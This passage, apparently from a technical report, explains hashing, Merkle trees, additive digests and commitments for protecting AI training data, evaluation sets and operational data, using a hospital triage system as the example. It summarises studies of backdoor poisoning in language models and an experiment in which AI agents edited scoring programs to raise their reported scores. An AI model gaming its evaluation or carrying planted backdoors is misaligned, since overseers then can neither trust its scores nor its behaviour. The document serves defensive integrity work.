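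The words "leaf" and "node" in the formulas prevent a forgery. Without them, an attacker could join ℓ₁ to ℓ₂, ℓ₃ to ℓ₄ and so on, and present the four results as a dataset of four records with the same root as the real dataset of eight. The forged records would look like gibberish to a person, but a program might accept them.

### A million records, and more every day

Doubling the number of records adds only one level to the tree. A million records need 20 levels, because 2^20 is 1,048,576, so an inclusion proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. When one record changes, the program recomputes only its leaf and the 20 hashes above it, instead of the roughly two million hashes needed to build the tree from scratch. To do this, the program has to store the whole tree, which takes about 64 MB.

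Proofs are this short because each node has only two children. Some blockchains use trees with sixteen children per node, and a proof must then include the other fifteen at every level. Ethereum Improvement Proposals, Ethereum's design documents, give the size of such a proof at a depth of 12 as 15 × 32 × 12 = 5,760 bytes. A sixteen-way tree over a million records would have only five levels, but a proof would take 2,400 bytes.

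These savings apply only to checking single records. Verifying the whole dataset still requires reading and hashing all of it. *VeriX-Anon* (2026) describes a way for a client to check that a cloud company has anonymised its data as agreed, and it has the client recompute the entire tree for this reason. A tree can still speed up a full check, because many processors can hash different leaves at once.

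A Merkle tree can also show that a growing dataset has only gained records. Suppose a bedside monitor had stored eight readings yesterday and has twelve today. The logging software keeps yesterday's tree, builds a small tree over the four new readings, and hashes the two roots together to get today's root. Anyone who saved yesterday's root needs only the small tree's root to repeat the last step and compare the result with today's root. If somebody had altered one of the first eight readings, the two would not match. The documentation of *CT Merkle*, a software library for append-only logs, calls this a consistency proof, and transparency logs depend on it. The proof gives no assurance about the four new readings, which still need a signature.

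### What each leaf should cover

A tree protects only what the program puts into its leaves. Dahme showed how much damage changing labels alone could do by relabelling 48 of about 9,600 traffic recordings from "truck" to "car" and training a model on the result. The model mistook 95.7 per cent of trucks for cars, yet its overall accuracy was still 87.6 per cent, because fewer than 3 per cent of the recordings were of trucks. The 48 recordings were about a quarter of the trucks in the training data, so the same number of changes would do less harm to a more common class.

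Dahme's formula for hashing each recording includes the label, so a tree with those hashes as its leaves reveals all 48 changes, which a tree over the sound files alone would miss. The formula also includes a digest of the *spectrogram*, the picture of the sound that the model learns from. This protects against another attack he tried, in which he also stamped a small white square on each relabelled spectrogram without changing the sound file. The training program computes the root before it loads any data and stops if the root is wrong.

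The same design suits a test set, but if the reference answers are secret, every leaf needs a random string, just as separately published digests do. The proof for case 6 includes the leaf of case 5, so without the random string, a supplier who had case 5's description could find its label by trying all five levels.

### Locating a changed cell

Dahme's tree can identify an altered recording, but not the field within it that changed. To locate changes more precisely, Ali and Cassioli gave every cell of a table its own leaf. For example, the value 42 in row 3 of the "amount" column becomes the text "col:amount:3:42" before hashing. Each column forms a small tree, and a top-level tree joins the columns. Their software publishes the root on a blockchain, where nobody can alter it. Since anybody can publish a root there, the checker has to learn the owner's blockchain address in some other way,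 such as from the owner's website.

They tested the software on made-up tables of 50 rows, changing one random cell at a time, and compared it with an ordinary Merkle tree that had one leaf per row. Both trees detected the change in all eight trials at each size. The cell-by-cell tree located the exact cell, but took much longer to build:

| Columns in the table | Build time, leaf per cell | Build time, leaf per row | Ratio | Cells left to inspect with a leaf per row |
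|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.8 ms | 5.3 ms | 4.1 | 3 |
| 10 | 66.4 ms | 6.7 ms | 10.0 | 10 |
| 30 | 194.8 ms | 6.6 ms | 29.7 | 30 |

As Ali and Cassioli say, the perfect score is unsurprising because every cell has its own leaf. The build times are more informative. A table with 800 rows and 10 columns took 995 ms, or about an eighth of a millisecond per cell. If the time grew in proportion to the number of rows, a million rows would take about 20 minutes. The software used a web browser's hashing functions, so a program written for speed would probably be much faster, but none of the test files was larger than 2 MB.

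Other edits were harder to locate. When Ali and Cassioli inserted one row into a table of 20, the software reported every later row as changed, because each leaf contains a row number and the insertion had shifted those numbers. If the hospital inserted a new drug into its dose table, the real change would be hard to find among the false alarms. The hospital could avoid this by putting the drug's code in the leaf instead of its row number and comparing leaves by code.

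The scheme as Ali and Cassioli describe it also has a small gap. When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, the program pairs the last one with itself, so a table with three columns has the same root as the same table with its third column repeated, unless the software rejects duplicate column names. A manifest that gives the number of columns and rows would close the gap.

Ali and Cassioli concede that a signed flat list of hashes would locate a single change as well as the tree does, and that the tree's compact root is only a modest advantage at the sizes they tested. They did not measure the flat list. For the hospital's 400 cases, the flat list is the better choice because its 12,800 bytes are easy to store and send and the software is simpler. A tree is worth the added complexity when people need to check a few records from a very large dataset without downloading the rest,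 or when the data keeps growing.

### Adding hashes together

Merkle trees are awkward for data that changes constantly or arrives in a different order each time. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) compares several ways to protect a constantly changing database of settings, which the company copied to many machines that passed updates on to one another. If Facebook signed each update, a machine that had been offline for 500 updates would have to verify 500 signatures. If it signed the whole database, it would have to reread all of it after every change. With a Merkle tree, updates would be quick only on machines that kept the entire tree in memory.

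Facebook chose an *additive hash*, a hash of a set that a program can update by adding or subtracting the hashes of single records. Its version, LtHash, turns each record into a list of 1,024 numbers between 0 and 65,535. The digest of the database is the sum of these lists:

*H*(*D*) = *h*(1, *r*₁) + *h*(2, *r*₂) + … + *h*(*m*, *r*ₘ)

The program adds the lists position by position. Each total wraps around to zero at 65,536, like a car's odometer, so the digest always takes up 2,048 bytes. LtHash belongs to a family called *lattice hashes*, named after the branch of mathematics its security relies on.

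A miniature version with three numbers that wrap around at 100 shows how an update works. A dose table has three drugs, and a pharmacist reduces the dose of drug B from 20 mg to 10 mg:

| Step | Three-number hash |
|---|---|
| Drug A, 5 mg | 12, 80, 45 |
| Drug B, 20 mg | 70, 33, 91 |
| Drug C, 2 mg | 25, 9, 60 |
| Digest of the table (sum) | 7, 22, 96 |
| Subtract drug B, 20 mg | 37, 89, 5 |
| Add drug B, 10 mg, with hash 41, 58, 3 | 78, 47, 8 |

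Adding up the hashes of the three current rows also gives 78, 47, 8. The program had reached the same result without reading the rows for drugs A and C, and it would have needed no more work if the table had a billion rows.

Solana, a blockchain, uses the method at a much larger scale. *Homomorphic Hashing of Account State* (Prumo, Cesena and colleagues, 2024) proposed an additive hash over all accounts on the network, to support billions of accounts. Previously, each block of transactions contained a hash of only the accounts it changed. According to Helius, the new design keeps a single 2,048-byte hash of all accounts and updates it by adding and subtracting account hashes instead of rebuilding a Merkle tree.

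These quick updates don't detect tampering in other rows, because the program computes the new digest without reading them. The new digest describes the table as it should be. If an intruder has altered drug C's row on the disk, the update will still go through normally. Only a full scan, which hashes every row and compares the total with the signed digest, will reveal the change.

Subtraction also needs care, because LtHash's function for removing a record does not check whether the record was ever added, according to comments in Meta's published source code (Meta, 2025). If the pharmacy's software subtracts "drug B, 25 mg" when the table had 20 mg, the digest will be wrong from then on, and every later scan will fail even though nobody has tampered with the data.

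An additive hash cannot locate a change, and it has no equivalent of an inclusion proof. The hospital cannot prove that a record is in the table by giving the auditor the sum of all the other hashes, because a forger could subtract any false record's hash from the digest and present the remainder as that sum.

For a dataset of a million records, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Trusted value | Hashing after one record changes | Data needed to check one record | Can locate a change |
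|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digest | 32 bytes | The whole dataset | The whole dataset | No |
| Signed list | 32 MB | One record and the list | The record and the list | Yes |
| Merkle tree | 32 bytes | 21 short hashes | The record and 640 bytes | Yes, with the original tree |
| Additive hash | 2,048 bytes | The old and new versions of the record | The whole dataset | No |

### When the order matters

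A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. This suits a dose table, where the triage system looks up each drug by its code, so row order doesn't matter. But order can matter in a list of rules. If the triage system applies the first rule that fits a patient, an attacker could move "send home if temperature is normal" above "admit if there is chest pain" without changing a plain sum.

The remedy is to hash each record together with its position, as Facebook's formula does. *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash* (Maitin-Shepard, Tibouchi and Aranha, 2016) describes the general method of treating the list as a set of pairs, each containing a position and a record. Inserting a rule at the top then changes every later position, so the program has to subtract nearly all the old hashes and add new ones.

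Every record should have a unique identifier, even if the order of the records doesn't matter. The documentation of *lthash-rs 1.0.1*, another implementation of LtHash, notes that adding the same record 65,536 times leaves the digest unchanged, because every number in it wraps round to its starting value. An attacker could therefore add 65,536 copies of one poisoned example to a training set without changing the digest. If each copy had a unique identifier, the hashes would differ and no longer cancel out.

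Some programmers combine record hashes with XOR, the bit-by-bit operation in the HMAC formula, instead of adding them. This is insecure at any practical digest length. As Maitin-Shepard and colleagues explain, an attacker can produce any chosen *n*-bit digest by hashing roughly *n* records and solving linear equations to find which ones to include. For a 256-bit digest, a laptop could do this in a fraction of a second.

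### Checking data as it reaches the GPU

Developers usually shuffle their training data before each pass, so records reach the GPU in a different order every time. Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry, their system for signing datasets and models, to handle this reordering. As each batch arrives, Sentry hashes the records and adds the results to a running total. If the data comes from several publishers, it keeps a separate total for each. After the last batch, it compares each total with the publisher's signed digest.

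Sentry hashes data on the GPU itself. Some computers can now send data straight from the disk to the GPU, and checking it on the main processor would require sending it there first. For models, Sentry can build a Merkle tree in which thousands of GPU threads each hash a block of 8,192 bytes. It can also give each layer its own digest, so a developer who retrains a few layers can show that the others are unchanged.

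Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, and compared it with ordinary signing software on a 64-core processor. Their headline result for models is a 269-fold speedup on GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA3. With SHA-256, the speedup on the same GPU was 1.1 to 30 times, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. The processor also hashed each model sequentially while the GPU used a tree, so part of the speedup comes from the tree rather than the GPU. A tree hash spread over all 64 cores would have been a tougher comparison.

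The test datasets were the training portions of CIFAR10 (about 50,000 small photographs) and Hellaswag (about 40,000 sentence-completion questions). Authentication alone became up to 180 times faster. The whole process of loading, decoding, checking and preparing the data, which is the time a developer would notice, became up to 27 times faster for the photographs and up to 10 times faster for the questions, partly because Sentry also moved the decoding to the GPU. In small batches of 32 records, authentication took up 13 per cent of the total time for the photographs and 5 per cent for the questions, compared with 41 and 76 per cent on the CPU. With this little overhead, a developer could reasonably check the data on every run. However, CIFAR10's training images total only about 150 MB, so the results are weak evidence about datasets of many terabytes.

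With a running total, Sentry cannot check a dataset's signature until it has read every batch. If any records were altered, the model has already trained on them by then, and the developer has to discard the work. An evaluation program can withhold the score until the check passes. That would not work for the triage system, which would show a nurse a false dose before the check finished. The check also fails unless the program reads every record exactly once. Many training programs drop the last batch if it is incomplete. With 50,000 photographs in batches of 128, that would leave out 80 photographs and make a genuine dataset fail.

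Dahme's program avoids the late warning by checking the root first, but somebody could change the data after the check and before the program uses it. A program could avoid both problems by checking each record against a signed list of digests as the record arrives. The list would take 32 bytes of memory per record, which is only 1.6 MB for CIFAR10.

A more serious concern is that Sentry's digests don't seem to cover labels. Gan and Ghodsi describe an image's digest as a hash of its pixels, and for CIFAR10 they hash blocks of 3,072 bytes, exactly the size of one image, which leaves no room for the label. Sentry stores the label beside the digest. If the system works as they describe it, an attacker could relabel every truck as a car without changing the dataset's digest. Hashing each record's identifier, label and pixels together, as Dahme does, would fix this, and the dataset's digest would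 still not depend on the order of the records.

### How long an additive digest has to be

Sentry's additive digest is 64 bytes long and contains 32 numbers. Gan and Ghodsi say they follow Facebook's LtHash implementation, which Kevin Lewi and colleagues specified in 2019, but its digest is 2,048 bytes long and contains 1,024 numbers. Facebook's code does not compile with fewer than 1,000 numbers, and according to its comments, the standard version has "over 200 bits of security".

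For an ordinary hash, 64 bytes would be more than enough. A sum is weaker because an attacker can adjust many records at once. He chooses *k* records and prepares a long list of harmless variants of each, for example by changing a few pixels. He then looks for one variant from each list so that together they add up to the total he wants. Wagner, in *A Generalized Birthday Problem*, found a fast way to do this in 2002. The attacker combines the lists in pairs and keeps only the sums whose last few digits are right. He then combines the surviving lists in pairs, fixes some more digits, and continues until one list is left. For an *n*-bit digest the work is about

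*k* · 2^(*n* / (1 + log₂ *k*))

With this method, Wagner could match a 256-bit sum over 128 blocks in about 2^40 steps, and he called a scheme for network disks that used such a sum "thoroughly broken". Including each record's position in its hash does not prevent the attack, because the attacker tries variants of each record without moving it.

Sentry's digest has 512 bits. By Wagner's formula, an attacker who can alter 128 records needs about 2^71 steps to match it, which is beyond most attackers. An attacker who can alter 32,768 of CIFAR10's 50,000 training photographs needs only about 2^47. At a billion steps a second, that would take 39 hours, although it would also require several terabytes of storage. This is an estimate from the formula, not a demonstrated attack, but no careful designer would accept such a margin. The attack is also worse than an ordinary collision because the attacker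 does not have to be the publisher. An outsider can try to match a digest that an honest publisher has already signed, and Maitin-Shepard and colleagues note that for any additive hash, this is no harder than finding a collision.

Sentry's short digest would therefore reveal accidents and simple tampering, but it probably would not protect a large dataset against a well-equipped attacker. The obvious solution is to use all 2,048 bytes, but each record would then need 32 times as much hash output, so Gan and Ghodsi's timings for additive hashing would no longer apply. The weakness does not affect the Merkle trees that Sentry can use for models.

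Maitin-Shepard and colleagues produce a more compact digest by turning each record into a point on an elliptic curve and adding the points. The digest is about 32 bytes long and gives about 127 bits of security. Their program processed more than three million records a second on a 4 GHz Intel processor. But the method relies on the same mathematical problem as elliptic-curve signatures, so a large quantum computer would break it. The longer lattice digest is safer for data that must remain verifiable for decades.

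### The same content in different bytes

All these methods hash bytes, and different bytes can have the same meaning. A dose of 5 mg may appear in a file as "5", "5.0" or "5.00". A spreadsheet program may sort the rows differently or end each line with two characters instead of one. Compressing the same table twice can produce two different files, because some formats store the time of compression. Any of these differences changes the digest. A hospital that gets a false alarm every time somebody opens and saves a file will soon ignore the alarms.

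The usual solution is a *canonical form*, a single agreed way of writing content as bytes. For the dose table, the hospital could sort the rows by drug code, fix the order of the columns, write every dose as a whole number of micrograms (so 5 mg is always "5000"), and use one text encoding and one kind of line ending. Two programs that followed these rules would get the same digest from the same table, whatever format it arrived in.

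Sentry achieves a similar effect by hashing decoded content, such as an image's array of pixels, so a publisher can repack a photograph in another lossless format without invalidating the signature. Saving the photograph as a lower-quality JPEG changes the pixels, and only a similarity fingerprint, which tolerates small differences, could still link the two versions. Ali and Cassioli's software similarly sorts a model's arrays of numbers by name before building the tree, so their order in the file does not matter. But it includes each array's number format in the leaf, so it detects a conversion from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

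A digest of decoded content does not cover anything the decoder discards, such as the patient's name in the header of an X-ray file. An attacker could switch the names on two X-rays, and both files would pass the check. The program also has to decode a file before checking it, so a malicious file can exploit a flaw in the decoder before the program can reject it. A digest of the original file would let the program reject the malicious one without decoding it.

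Two JPEG decoders may also round a pixel to slightly different shades, which would make a genuine photograph fail the check. Padding can cause a similar problem for text. Sentry pads the Hellaswag questions in each batch to the same length, so if the hash covered the padding, a question's digest could depend on the other questions in its batch. The publisher therefore has to specify the exact stage at which to compute the hash.

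The most dangerous case is when the program that checks the data interprets it differently from the program that uses it. In Britain "1,500" means one thousand five hundred, while in Germany it means one and a half. Suppose the genuine table has a dose of 1500 micrograms and an attacker changes it to "1,500". A checking program with British settings would convert both to the same canonical form and approve the file. If the triage system had German settings, it would read a dose a thousand times too small. The hospital can prevent this by having the triage system load the canonical version that the checker produced instead of the file it checked.

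Canonical rules can also remove too much. A rule that strips leading zeros would make patient numbers 0071 and 71 identical, and a rule that ignores capitalization would do the same to mg (milligram) and Mg (magnesium). A cautious publisher can put two digests in the manifest, one of the exact file and one of its canonical content. If the file's digest doesn't match but the content's does, somebody has probably just saved the table in another format, and the hospital can investigate without taking the triage system offline.

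## Evaluation sets: how small changes alter results, and what experiments show

The hospital's 400 test cases avoid most of these difficulties because they fit in one small file that is quick to hash and rarely changes. But the hospital measures every candidate model against the answers in that file, so altering it can skew the results for all of them.

### Four answers out of 400

Suppose the hospital raises its pass mark from 90 to 95 per cent, which is 380 of the 400 cases. A supplier's model matches the panel on 376 and fails. If somebody replaces the panel's answer with the model's in four of the 24 cases it got wrong, its score rises to 380 and it passes. The same edits can make a better model fail. A rival that had matched the panel on 382 cases, including those four, drops to 378.

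Accidental damage is very unlikely to raise the score in this way. If a fault randomly changed four reference answers to other urgency levels, most of the changes would fall on cases the model had answered correctly, and each of those would lower its score by a point. With five urgency levels, the chance that all four changes would raise the score is about 1 in 25 million.

The score itself gives no warning of the edits. A test of 400 cases is only a sample, and for a model whose true rate of agreement with the panel is *p*, the score varies between samples with a standard deviation of

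√( *p*(1 − *p*) / 400 )

For *p* = 0.94 this is 1.2 percentage points, more than the one point the edits added. On a fresh set of 400 cases, such a model would reach the pass mark by luck nearly a quarter of the time. A reviewer who expected 94 per cent and saw 95 would therefore have no reason to investigate, but comparing digests would reveal even a single edited answer. For the same reason, the hospital shouldn't let four cases decide whether a model passes. With 4,000 cases, luck would affect the score less, and a cheat would need 40 edits to add one point.

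### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Public rankings of models can be just as sensitive. On Chatbot Arena, a website, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rank sports players. If two models have scores θ₁ and θ₂, the probability that the first wins a vote is

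*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁ − θ₂)))

A program calculates the scores that best fit all the votes. Each vote influences the scores in proportion to the gap between the result and the predicted probability. If a model with a predicted 95 per cent chance of winning loses, that loss has 19 times as much influence as a win would have had.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched a dataset of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for the most influential ones. Removing two of them moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. The version that moved up had lost those two votes to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that reversing three chosen votes in the same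 dataset also changed the leader. Up to 30 random changes barely moved the ranking as a whole.

Other rankings are harder to change. MT-Bench uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, and Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes to change the top-ranked model. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 13 times as many changes on average when they required the new order to be clear of statistical uncertainty.

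Nobody tampered with the votes in either study, and two versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores can easily swap places. The results show how little someone would have to change the stored votes to alter a close contest. A signed digest would reveal such changes, but not false votes cast on the website, because the site would store those like any others.

### The case for protecting training data first

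Official advice covers training data more than evaluation data. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend hashes for AI data in general, but in their advice on quantum-resistant signatures they name only the datasets used for training, fine-tuning and other steps that change a model's parameters. Microsoft's VAMP design made protection of the evaluation set optional.

Experiments on poisoning support this priority. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reports experiments on 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers planted documents in the training text to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour, in this case producing gibberish, that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.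 A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models' training text, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the total. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models much harder to poison.

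*SilentCall* (2026) describes a similar pattern in fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training. Of 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when those examples made up 49 per cent of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. The number an attacker needs seems to vary with the behaviour and the kind of training, but adding clean data does little to protect the model.

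In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test. They trained models on 100 billion tokens (fragments of words), of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor still worked on 92.7 per cent of test prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5 per cent with another. The backdoor counted as working on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

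Together, the two studies do not prove that 250 documents can corrupt a finished agent. Hu and colleagues' 0.1 per cent of poisoned data was 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 500,000 tokens, close to the number in those documents, the attack on their largest model still sometimes succeeded.

The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. The 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks when poisoned and 58.3 per cent when clean. An untouched evaluation set would therefore not have exposed the backdoor, which weakens any claim that a well-protected test makes up for unprotected training data.

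These experiments are good evidence that training data is the more dangerous target, but weaker evidence that developers should hash it first. The poisoned documents were in the collection before training began, so a digest computed at the start of training would have matched at every later check. The hashing itself would be quick. The largest of Souly and colleagues' training sets would fill about a terabyte, which a laptop hashing 400 megabytes a second could process in about three quarters of an hour.

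A reference digest is more useful for the test set than for training data. The hospital's panel wrote the test answers and knows which version it approved, so the main threat is a later edit, which a hash detects. Nobody has read all the documents in a large training set, and much of the danger comes from documents that were already harmful when they arrived. The hospital also doesn't have the supplier's training data, so it should start with the test set. A developer has the resources to hash both, but needs to screen training documents for poisoning before relying on their digests.

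### When agents can edit the scoring code

An AI agent that builds a model often works in the same folder as the test for that model. NIST warns that scoring functions must resist gaming or subversion by the models they assess, and that this is particularly difficult when the model is an agent. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents interfered with the scoring and which defences worked.

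Atinafu and Cohen set three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small photographs and judging whether film reviews were positive. In each run, or *episode*, an agent received a fresh folder with the data, a training program and a scoring program, and could propose edits to any of the files. The agent was one of two small language models, TinyLlama or a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Atinafu and Cohen compared four sets of access rules. For each model under each set of rules, they ran 120 episodes with a scripted attack, 120 controls in which the agent made no edits, and 240 unscripted episodes in which they asked the agent to improve the score without mentioning tampering. They ran 3,840 episodes in all.

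| Access rules | Scripted attack: false score | Scripted attack: test data read during training | Unscripted agents: false score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scoring with a clean external copy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| No access to test data during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results were the same for both models. Each protection stopped one attack and had no effect on the other, so an evaluator needs both. Unscripted agents tried to change the scoring in half of the episodes. The logs show no agent reading the test data during training, but the logging could miss files that a separate program opened on the agent's behalf.

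Atinafu and Cohen call the second set of rules "evalhashlock", which combines a hash with a clean copy of the scoring program. The hash detected edits by showing that the program in the agent's folder no longer matched the original. On its own, it would have left a false score in place until somebody acted on the mismatch. The system prevented edits from affecting the result by taking the score from the clean copy, which the agent could not reach. That score would have been right even without the hash, but there would have been no digest to reveal the agent's edits. The zeros in the table for false scores are partly a matter of definition, since under those rules the system replaced the reported score with the trusted one.

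Atinafu and Cohen reached the figure of one half by counting any proposed edit to the scoring program as an attempt, so an agent that tidied the code or fixed a real bug would count along with one that cheated. Some of the edits clearly raised the reported score above the true one, but the published rates do not separate these from harmless edits.

The rate of one half may also come from the experiment's design. The unscripted episodes were divided equally between two types of agent, "naive" and "instruction", and Atinafu and Cohen report only the combined rate. If one type edited the scoring program every time and the other never did, the combined rate would be exactly one half for both models, as reported. Chance would rarely produce such an even result, although rounding could hide some variation. Separate rates for the two types would show whether this split explains the result. Without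 them, the experiment shows that agents can interfere with scoring without being told to, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often agents in general will. Both models are also far weaker than the agents companies now use.

The controls produced no false alarms, but this is weak reassurance because the control agent made no edits. A better control agent would have made useful, permitted changes elsewhere in the folder. In 11 of the 240 control episodes without protection, the reported score differed from the trusted one for some reason other than an edit by the agent. Atinafu and Cohen sensibly classed these episodes as inconclusive rather than as tampering.

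Using the clean copy added 25 to 31 per cent to the median running time of unscripted episodes. Hashing can't account for most of this, since a short program takes well under a millisecond to hash. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the increase to extra rounds of evaluation and trusted scoring. In the controls, both protections together added only about 2 per cent.

The experiment covered edits to the scoring program and reading of the test data, but not edits to the reference answers, the attack that would let the supplier's model pass at the hospital. Even a clean scoring program would compute a false score if the reference answers had been altered, so the hospital needs to keep the questions and answers with the clean copy of the program, out of the agent's reach.

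### Code, prompts and splits

A digest that covers only the questions and answers does not detect changes to the test set-up, which can also alter a score. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 set-ups. The set-ups differed in the order of the options, the wording and layout of the prompt, and the method of reading the model's choice. Some scored the model's written answer, while others scored the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31 to 89 per cent depending on the set-up. Four models came first under at least one set-up.

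Parupudi regards all 26 set-ups as equally defensible, though an evaluator might prefer to judge a chat model only by the answers it writes. The range still shows how much a person could gain by changing the set-up after seeing the results, without changing any digest of the questions. The method of reading the answer mattered most, followed by the prompt format and then the order of the options. In the standard set-up, the first option was correct for all 679 questions from one of the four benchmarks, so a model that always chose the first option would have got full marks on them.

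The *split*, the list that assigns each record to training, validation or testing, also needs protection. The supplier's model failed with 376 correct answers out of 400. If somebody moved five of the cases it got wrong from the test list to the validation list, its score would rise to 376 out of 395, or 95.2 per cent, and it would pass. Every case and answer would still match its own digest, so checking those digests would not reveal the change.

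The hospital's manifest should therefore cover everything that can change the score:

- the 400 cases, their reference answers and the list of which cases are in the test
- the exact prompt, including any worked examples and the order of the options
- the scoring program, the versions of the software libraries it uses, and the rule for turning its output into a pass or fail
- the settings for running the model, such as the limit on the length of its answers and any random seed

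The test program should also record the digest of the model it tested, because a supplier could otherwise submit one model for the test and deliver another.

### Leaked answers leave the digest unchanged

Reading or copying a file doesn't change its digest. If an employee sends a copy of the 400 cases to the supplier, a model trained on the copy can get nearly full marks on a test set that still passes every integrity check. In Atinafu and Cohen's scripted attacks, the rule that locked only the scoring had this weakness. The leak showed up in a log of which files the training program had opened.

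Preventing leaks takes access controls and encryption. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a system that tests a model inside hardware that encrypts its memory, so the developer does not see the questions and the evaluator does not see the model's parameters. In its first live use, the system tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. A second test used private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Such a system keeps the questions from leaking during the test, but it can't undo an earlier leak.

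### Committing to a secret test set

If the hospital never shows anyone its test set, a supplier whose model failed may suspect that the hospital changed the answers after seeing the results. The hospital can address this suspicion, without revealing the questions in advance, by using a *commitment*. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines a commitment scheme as one that is both *hiding*, so that the commitment reveals nothing about the content, and *binding*, so that nobody can later present different content as what they committed to.

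The hospital can build one from an ordinary hash function. It generates a random string *s* of 32 bytes, called a *salt*, and joins it to the test file *F*:

*C* = SHA-256( *s* ‖ *F* )

The hospital publishes *C* before the supplier delivers the model, ideally with an independent time-stamp, and keeps *s* and *F* secret. If there is a dispute after the test, it gives both to the supplier or to an auditor, who repeats the calculation and compares the result with *C*. The hospital could cheat only by finding two test files and salts with the same digest, a collision in SHA-256.

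Without the salt, the digest would still be binding, but a supplier could guess a short answer key. A key with 20 yes-or-no answers has only 1,048,576 possible versions, which a laptop could hash in about a second. The hospital's key is safer because 400 answers, each with five possible levels, give about 4 × 10^279 combinations. Even so, a supplier with what might be a stolen copy of the test could hash it and learn from a match with the unsalted digest that the copy was genuine. A secret salt prevents both the guessing and this check.

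A public salt offers much less protection. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes tests on dangerous subjects such as bioterrorism, in which experts publish the questions with only the hashes of the answers. Anyone can then check a model's answers against the hashes, but can't read the correct answers directly. Each question serves as the salt for its own answer. This stops an attacker from using one precomputed table of hashes for every question, but not from hashing guesses for each question separately. Bricman therefore recommends questions with obscure but unambiguous answers, and a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. At that speed, trying all five urgency levels for each of the hospital's 400 cases would take at most about 33 hours. The method therefore works much better for answers such as the name of an unusual chemical than for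 choices from a short list.

A commitment to the whole file forces the hospital to reveal everything or nothing. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a system for revealing a fair sample. The hospital would give each case its own salt, hash each case with its salt and sign the list of results. If all the cases shared a salt, revealing it for one case would let people start guessing the others. The list takes about 67 bytes per case, or 27 kilobytes for the hospital.

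The hospital then registers the list with several independent servers. A public network issues a new random number every three seconds, and a number that appears after the registration determines which cases the hospital must reveal. The hospital can't choose its best cases, and anyone can repeat the selection to check it. If *k* of the *n* cases are faulty and the hospital reveals *m* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty case is

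*P* = 1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*)

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* cases from *n*. With 50 faulty cases among 1,000, a sample of 100 finds at least one with a probability of 99.6 per cent. But if the hospital's set had four false answers when it made the commitment, a sample of 40 from the 400 would include one of them only 34 per cent of the time. Sampling is good at exposing a careless test set and poor at finding the few edits that decide a close result.

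A dishonest hospital could improve its chances by registering the same cases several times with different salts and showing only the most favorable sample. With five attempts, it would almost certainly get at least one sample without a false answer. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by having the parties agree on a name for the audit beforehand. An honest server accepts only one commitment under each name, and the supplier asks every server they agreed to use which commitment it holds. One honest server is enough, provided that the supplier refuses audits under any other name.

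The supplier should commit to its model in the same way before it learns anything about the cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a certification process in which the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model, so it can fit the model to the audit.

A commitment cannot show that the hospital included all the cases it should have, or that the supplier had not already seen them. Each audit also makes some of the secret cases public. After ten separate draws of 10 per cent, about 65 per cent of the cases would be public, and the hospital would have to write new ones and commit to the new set.

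## Operational data: checking what a running system reads

A model that passes an untampered test can still give wrong answers on the ward if somebody alters the data it reads there. If an intruder changes a drug's dose in the hospital's table, the model uses the false dose at the next lookup, and nobody repeats the 400 test cases in between. A poisoned training record, by contrast, has no effect until the next round of training.

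The harm grows with the time before someone notices. If *r* patients a day need the drug and the pharmacy checks the table every *T* days, an alteration at a random moment affects *rT*/2 patients on average before the next check. With six patients a day, that average is 21 patients for a weekly check and one patient per eight alterations for an hourly check. The NSA guidance tells developers to verify a database's certificate whenever a training run opens it. A triage system reads its data all day, so it needs a similar check each time it loads a file or reads a record.

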